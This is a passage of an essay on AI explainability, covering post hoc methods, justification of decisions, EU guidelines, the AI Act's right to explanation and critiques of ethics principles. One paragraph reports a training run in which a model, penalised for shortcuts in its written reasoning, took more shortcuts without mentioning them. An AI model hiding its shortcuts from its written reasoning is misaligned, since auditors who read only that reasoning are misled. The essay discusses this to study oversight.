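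People most want reasons when they cannot verify the output, and Robbins argues that post hoc methods fail in those cases. The patterns in a complex model may not correspond to any human concept, in which case nobody can check whether an explanation describes them accurately. For example, a hiring model might use a combination of features that nobody recognises as a proxy for race. Robbins compares a post hoc method to an outside committee that guesses how a hiring committee made its choice without ever speaking to it.

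People can often check only some of a model's decisions against the outcome. Doctors take a biopsy when the software flags a mole, but a cancer that it labels harmless may go unexamined for months. A bank finds out whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have. People can also test part of an explanation without inspecting the model's internals. If the bank tells an applicant that his income was decisive, it can raise the income on his form, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. Buijsman points out that counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would reverse an output, are accurate in this respect. They don't reveal why the decision boundary lies where it does, and the test could miss a hidden proxy for race, but an explanation that passes some tests is still more useful than one nobody can test.

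Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like the system's own explanation of its answer. Google (October 2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who read only the written reasoning would have seen an improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

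A model's written reasoning can help to answer "how does it work?", but only if someone compares it with what the model did. Its usefulness also depends on whether developers rewarded or penalised its wording during training.

### Justifying the decision instead

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* analysed 34 publications in the medical literature and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Babic and colleagues agree with Robbins that the demand for reasons applies to decisions, and propose that people should justify an AI system's decisions instead of trying to explain how it works.

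Babic and colleagues base their case on a distinction from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is the one that moves a person to act, while a normative reason counts in favour of the act. Suppose John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the donation service will test it. His wish to be tested explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. Post hoc methods are meant to provide something like a motivating reason, but they cannot. They argue that these methods don't provide a good normative reason either, because a technical approximation does not reliably track moral considerations.

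Suppose an algorithm puts a patient, Tom, 57th in the queue for a kidney. He could know which variables put him there and still not know whether his place is fair. A rule that lowered the chances of anyone with a red sports car would be easy to understand, but nobody should trust it. On this view, Tom needs a moral justification for his place that considers how badly each patient needs a kidney and how likely the transplant is to succeed, and that perhaps rules out race whatever the consequences. People have to provide that justification, and those responsible are to blame if the decision is unjustified. The proposal keeps the accountability part of explicability but gives up much of the intelligibility part.

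Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and does not investigate what actually moved the judge. They allow an exception for bribery in a footnote, but it may be more important than they suggest. A hidden proxy for race would corrupt Tom's queue much as a bribe corrupts a trial, and a hospital could still write a respectable justification for his place in it. Comparing outcomes would expose a crude case, such as Babic and colleagues' example of a queue with 50 white patients in front of 50 younger, healthier Black patients. A proxy that affected only a few patients would be much harder to find that way.

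Zerilli defends a less demanding idea of explanation in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, arguing that an account in the everyday language of reasons will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided the account tracks the system's behaviour. If so, Tom's hospital needs some explanation to justify its decision, but the explanation need not describe the model's internal calculations.

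### What happens when people use the output

London and others who think reliability is enough assume that an accurate system will produce good outcomes. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) also judges systems by their outcomes, but argues that in most high-stakes settings a person decides how to use the output and may use it badly. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. Participants scored 55.5% without the system and 53.9% with it, because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with it. The Copenhagen dispatchers fit the same pattern.

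More accurate systems can also make people careless. Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI help in evaluating 44 candidates. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, and spent less time on the task.

These experiments show that accuracy is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would fix the problem. Buijsman reports that feature scores and counterfactuals have done little to improve people's decisions, or even their ability to predict what a system will do. In a study that Robbins cites, SHAP merely confused participants with advanced mathematical training. Buijsman infers that the methods have so far failed to produce understanding, so the effect of understanding remains largely untested. This inference is fair, though it is also convenient for defenders of explanations.

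Robbins's remark in 2019 that researchers had made little progress is now partly out of date. De Jong and colleagues (2025) reduced overreliance with partial explanations that made the system's answers easier to check. Researchers can also now isolate parts of a neural network that cause particular behaviour and adjust them to change it, although Buijsman warns that the adjustments often have unintended effects. Progress has been greater for developers who want to repair a model than for applicants who want to know why a bank rejected them.

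Buijsman proposes using opaque systems in a different role. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system examined the scans independently, and either could send a woman for further tests. A health insurer described by Zerilli and colleagues uses software to pay the claims it scores highly and passes the rest to employees, who judge them without AI help. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can give reasons for it. Buijsman agrees with Robbins that decisions are what need explaining, but would use opaque models in high-stakes settings from which Robbins would largely exclude them.

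The separation is not perfect. The insurer tells its employees that the claims they receive are complicated, but the employees may guess that the software flagged the claims as doubtful and look for grounds to refuse them. The software also determines who gets paid at once and who waits. If it sends one group's claims to the slow queue more often, every refusal could still come with a good explanation, and the insurer would discover the problem only by comparing the groups' waiting times.

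## The EU guidelines, the law that followed, and the case against principles

The EU asked for explanations before most of the experiments on how people use them had been done. In June 2018 the European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, and asked it to write ethics guidelines. Floridi was a member, as were Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, three of his co-authors on *AI4People*.

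### From five principles to four

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted all five principles and credited *AI4People* for them. The group gave explicability the motto "Operate transparently" and asked for systems that people with different levels of expertise can audit and understand. It also asked for "business model transparency", which Floridi and Cowls had not mentioned. This means telling people the intentions of a system's developers and of the organisations that use it.

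The draft required "accountability measures" under explicability, but the group also called for accountability under autonomy and justice. In a footnote, the group described explicability as a combination of "intelligibility" and "explainability", which both concern understanding, yet concluded that it captures accountability too. The draft made explicability a precondition for informed consent, then recommended informed consent as a way to achieve explicability.

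More than 500 people and organisations commented. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *Why are the AI Ethics Guidelines important?* (2019), many pointed out how hard it is to make AI systems fully explainable and wanted guidance suited to different uses. The group published its final text on 8 April 2019, with four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

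The guidelines kept explicability, a new addition whose status as a principle philosophers dispute, but dropped beneficence, one of the four principles it was meant to support. Part of beneficence's content remained in a practical requirement about social and environmental well-being. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by Smuha (2019), the lawyer who coordinated the group, lists beneficence among the most controversial points and adds that members often did not split according to the interests they represented.

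The final wording is more cautious than the draft. The group asks for transparent processes, open communication about what a system can do and what it is for, and decisions that are explainable "to the extent possible" to the people they affect. The group reasons that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information. For black boxes, it accepts other measures, such as traceability (records of the data and steps behind a decision) and auditability, provided the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. How much explicability a system needs depends on the context and on how serious a mistake would be. The group contrasts shopping recommendations with parole decisions.

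This sliding scale partly reflects Robbins's view that the demand for reasons applies to decisions. But a parole system can be both opaque and very consequential. The allowance for black boxes then lowers the demand for an explanation while the severity of a mistake raises it, and the principle has no rule for deciding between them. The closest thing to such a rule is a passage on trade-offs elsewhere in the guidelines, which Smuha quotes. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". The organisation that wants to use the system decides whether an acceptable trade-off exists.

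### Where accountability went

The group turned its four principles into seven requirements for practitioners, and in doing so separated the two halves of Floridi and Cowls's principle. It linked the requirement of transparency to explicability, but described accountability as "closely linked to the principle of fairness" (page 19 of the guidelines, quoted in PANELFIT's *Accountability*). In the final text, fairness has a procedural side, which requires that people be able to challenge a decision and obtain redress. To do so, they must be able to identify who is accountable for the decision.

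Floridi and Cowls's own argument gives some support for the move. Only their premise about justice needed accountability, and the AI HLEG likewise placed accountability with justice. The separation is also incomplete, because auditability appears both under explicability, as one of the substitutes for explanation, and in the accountability requirement. An auditor examining a bank's records may want to find out how the model works or who approved it, and will often need to know both.

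In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted principles that separate explainability from accountability. One covers transparency and explainability, including information that lets people challenge an outcome that harms them. Another makes those who develop and operate AI accountable, according to their roles, for its proper functioning and for respecting all the other principles. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, found no major difference between the two sets of guidelines, except that the EU's was clearer and more detailed. On this point, though, the OECD's arrangement is clearer, because someone has to answer for a system that is unsafe or unfair as well as for one that nobody can understand.

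### What became binding

In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a regulation whose heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. In Recital 27, part of the Act's introductory text, legislators credit the AI HLEG with "seven non-binding ethical principles". These are the seven requirements under a new name. Explicability is not one of them, though explainability appears within transparency. The recital defines every principle except accountability. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but impose no duties. The word "explicability" still appears in more technical documents, such as a specification from ETSI, a European standards body, which includes requirements for documenting a system's purpose.

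Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission's original proposal regulated the companies that make and use AI but gave no rights to the people affected, and this right was added later. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes it adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

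The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to systems listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and classifying emergency calls, so it would cover software like the system in the Copenhagen trial. It excludes fraud detection, one of Robbins's examples of harmless opacity. Software that reads medical scans mostly comes under the Act through medical-device law rather than Annex III, so most patients have no right to an explanation under Article 86 and must rely on their doctors' existing duties.

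The right is also narrower than intelligibility. A bank could comply by telling an applicant that a score counted for half of the assessment and that a loan officer refused the application because of existing debts. The bank would not have to describe how the model produced the score. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) has already published a manual for businesses that receive such requests.

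The right's start date is less clear. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the Commission's consolidated text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, shows no change to it. Read on its own, the article has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

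But Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in section 1 of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, also treats the provisions that define the high-risk framework as postponed. An applicant could reply that Annex III identifies the systems well enough and that legislators chose to leave Article 86 unchanged. The wording can support either reading. Even if the applicant is right, the bank may struggle to answer, because the supplier's duty to give it usable instructions is also postponed.

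### The Court of Justice on credit scores

An applicant who doesn't want to wait can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know why.

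The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have changed the result. If the company believes an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. *AI4People* had recommended something similar for commercially sensitive evidence.

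Babic and colleagues would let a hospital or bank justify a decision without showing what led the algorithm to its output. This would not satisfy the Court's requirement to explain what was "actually applied". A LIME explanation may not satisfy it either, because it describes only an approximation of the model. The Court suggests a counterfactual explanation, which the company can check against the real model, though it could still miss a hidden proxy for race.

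| | GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | Whoever controls the personal data, including a credit agency | The organisation that uses the system |
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those that rely on a listed system, even if a person decides |
| What they must explain | How the system actually used the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
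| Since when | May 2018 | August 2026 or December 2027, depending on the reading |

The GDPR's limit to solely automated decisions matters less than it once did. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already grant the same right, so it will mainly be used when a person gives real weight to factors besides the system's output before deciding.

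### Why a list of principles may change nothing

Before any of this became law, critics had argued that principles would not affect what developers do. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, made the fullest case in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). The new codes resembled the four principles of medical ethics, and Mittelstadt argued that those principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

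- Common aims and fiduciary duties. Doctors and patients both want the patient to recover, and doctors must put the patient's interests first. Developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of the people their systems affect.
- A professional history and norms. Medicine has a long tradition of what it means to be a good doctor, while AI developers come from many disciplines and share no such tradition.
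- Proven methods for putting principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and a stock of earlier cases.
- Legal and professional accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise, but a software developer usually has no licence to lose.

Mittelstadt thinks that without these supports, agreement on principles hides disagreement about what they require. Explicability is a good example, since the codes that Jobin and colleagues reviewed did not agree on what organisations should disclose. A company could decide that a help page is enough to satisfy the principle.

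In 2018, Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill directly tested whether a code of ethics affects people's decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, and compared their answers with a control group's. They observed no effect from the code.

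With 168 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and people may choose differently in a hypothetical scenario than at work, where a manager wants the product finished. A general code is also easier to ignore than an instruction to record who approved a model. The experiment is still evidence against the simplest hope for principles, that developers will decide better once they have read them.

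Developers who want to follow the principles also need tools. Morley and colleagues found that the available tools concentrated on methods for explaining models and paid more attention to protecting individuals than groups, and that many were hard to use in practice. The concentration on explaining models favours intelligibility over accountability, the other half of explicability. A tool that ranks the inputs to a loan model may help the bank's engineers understand it, but it doesn't establish who is accountable to the customer.

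### The charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and AI HLEG member, made a more political objection. On the day the group published its guidelines, Metzinger called them "ethics washing" in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, meaning that industry uses ethical debate to delay or replace regulation. By Metzinger's count, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. Metzinger had spent months drafting "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. They included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand or control. Other members objected to calling anything non-negotiable, and the final text has "critical concerns" instead.

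The group had therefore considered a strict form of explicability, which would have banned some systems, but settled for explanations where possible. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best available anywhere and signed them.

Smuha replies that critics who object to non-binding guidelines should blame the Commission, which asked for them. No member of the group used the right to publish a dissenting opinion, and in June 2019 the group recommended that the EU consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Smuha coordinated the group and was not a neutral observer, but the AI Act supports part of this reply because it is binding and bans social scoring. It also supports part of Metzinger's complaint, since lawmakers had to restore the red line against social scoring and never adopted one against systems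 that people cannot understand.

### Principles as an influence on culture

Elizabeth Seger's *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022) distinguishes two roles for principles. Developers can use them as a starting point for deriving rules and designs, but Seger agrees with the critics that principles work badly for this, for much the same reasons Mittelstadt gives. Principles can also influence the culture of the field by shaping what its members regard as a normal part of responsible work, and Seger thinks this is their main value.

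If Seger is right, principles could help to create the professional norms whose absence Mittelstadt regrets. McNamara and colleagues' result does not count against this, because nobody expects one reading of a code to change a culture. But Seger's claim is hard to disprove. There is no control group for a slow influence on norms, and people in the field might all talk about explicability and still build the same products.

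The European evidence of the principle's influence is clearer for lawmakers than for developers. The ideas can be traced from *AI4People* to the AI HLEG and then to the recitals of the AI Act. The principle's influence is easy to overstate, however, since the Court's ruling on credit scores, so far the strongest legal demand for an explanation, interprets a law that the EU adopted two years before *AI4People* appeared.

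### How far the law answers the objection

Binding law provides some of the accountability that Mittelstadt found missing. Constantino, in *Accountable AI*, argues that accountability depends on the obligations of both developers and the organisations that use their systems. Article 26 of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. This addresses the case in which the hospital and the supplier each thought the other would check the asthma graph, though the duty is among those postponed. Enforcement of the right to an explanation, in Article 86, is weaker. The Act as adopted in 2024 sets fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of many duties, but not for breaches of this article, so penalties depend on national law.

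Compensation may depend less on explanations in future. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software in products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove that a product was defective, and a defect is likely, the court must presume one. The manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption or pay, so the law can hold it accountable even if nobody can explain how the model reached its output.

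The law has done less to address Mittelstadt's other three points. A statute cannot give a bank and its rejected applicants a common aim, and a professional tradition takes time to develop. Methods for putting principles into practice are still at an early stage. Söderlund (2025), in *AI Transparency in Trustworthy AI*, argues that lawmakers must translate transparency into clearly defined measures before it can achieve what they expect. For systems that are not high-risk, *Recital 165* only encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. Apart from narrower duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, developers of those systems are in much the same position as Mittelstadt described in 2019.
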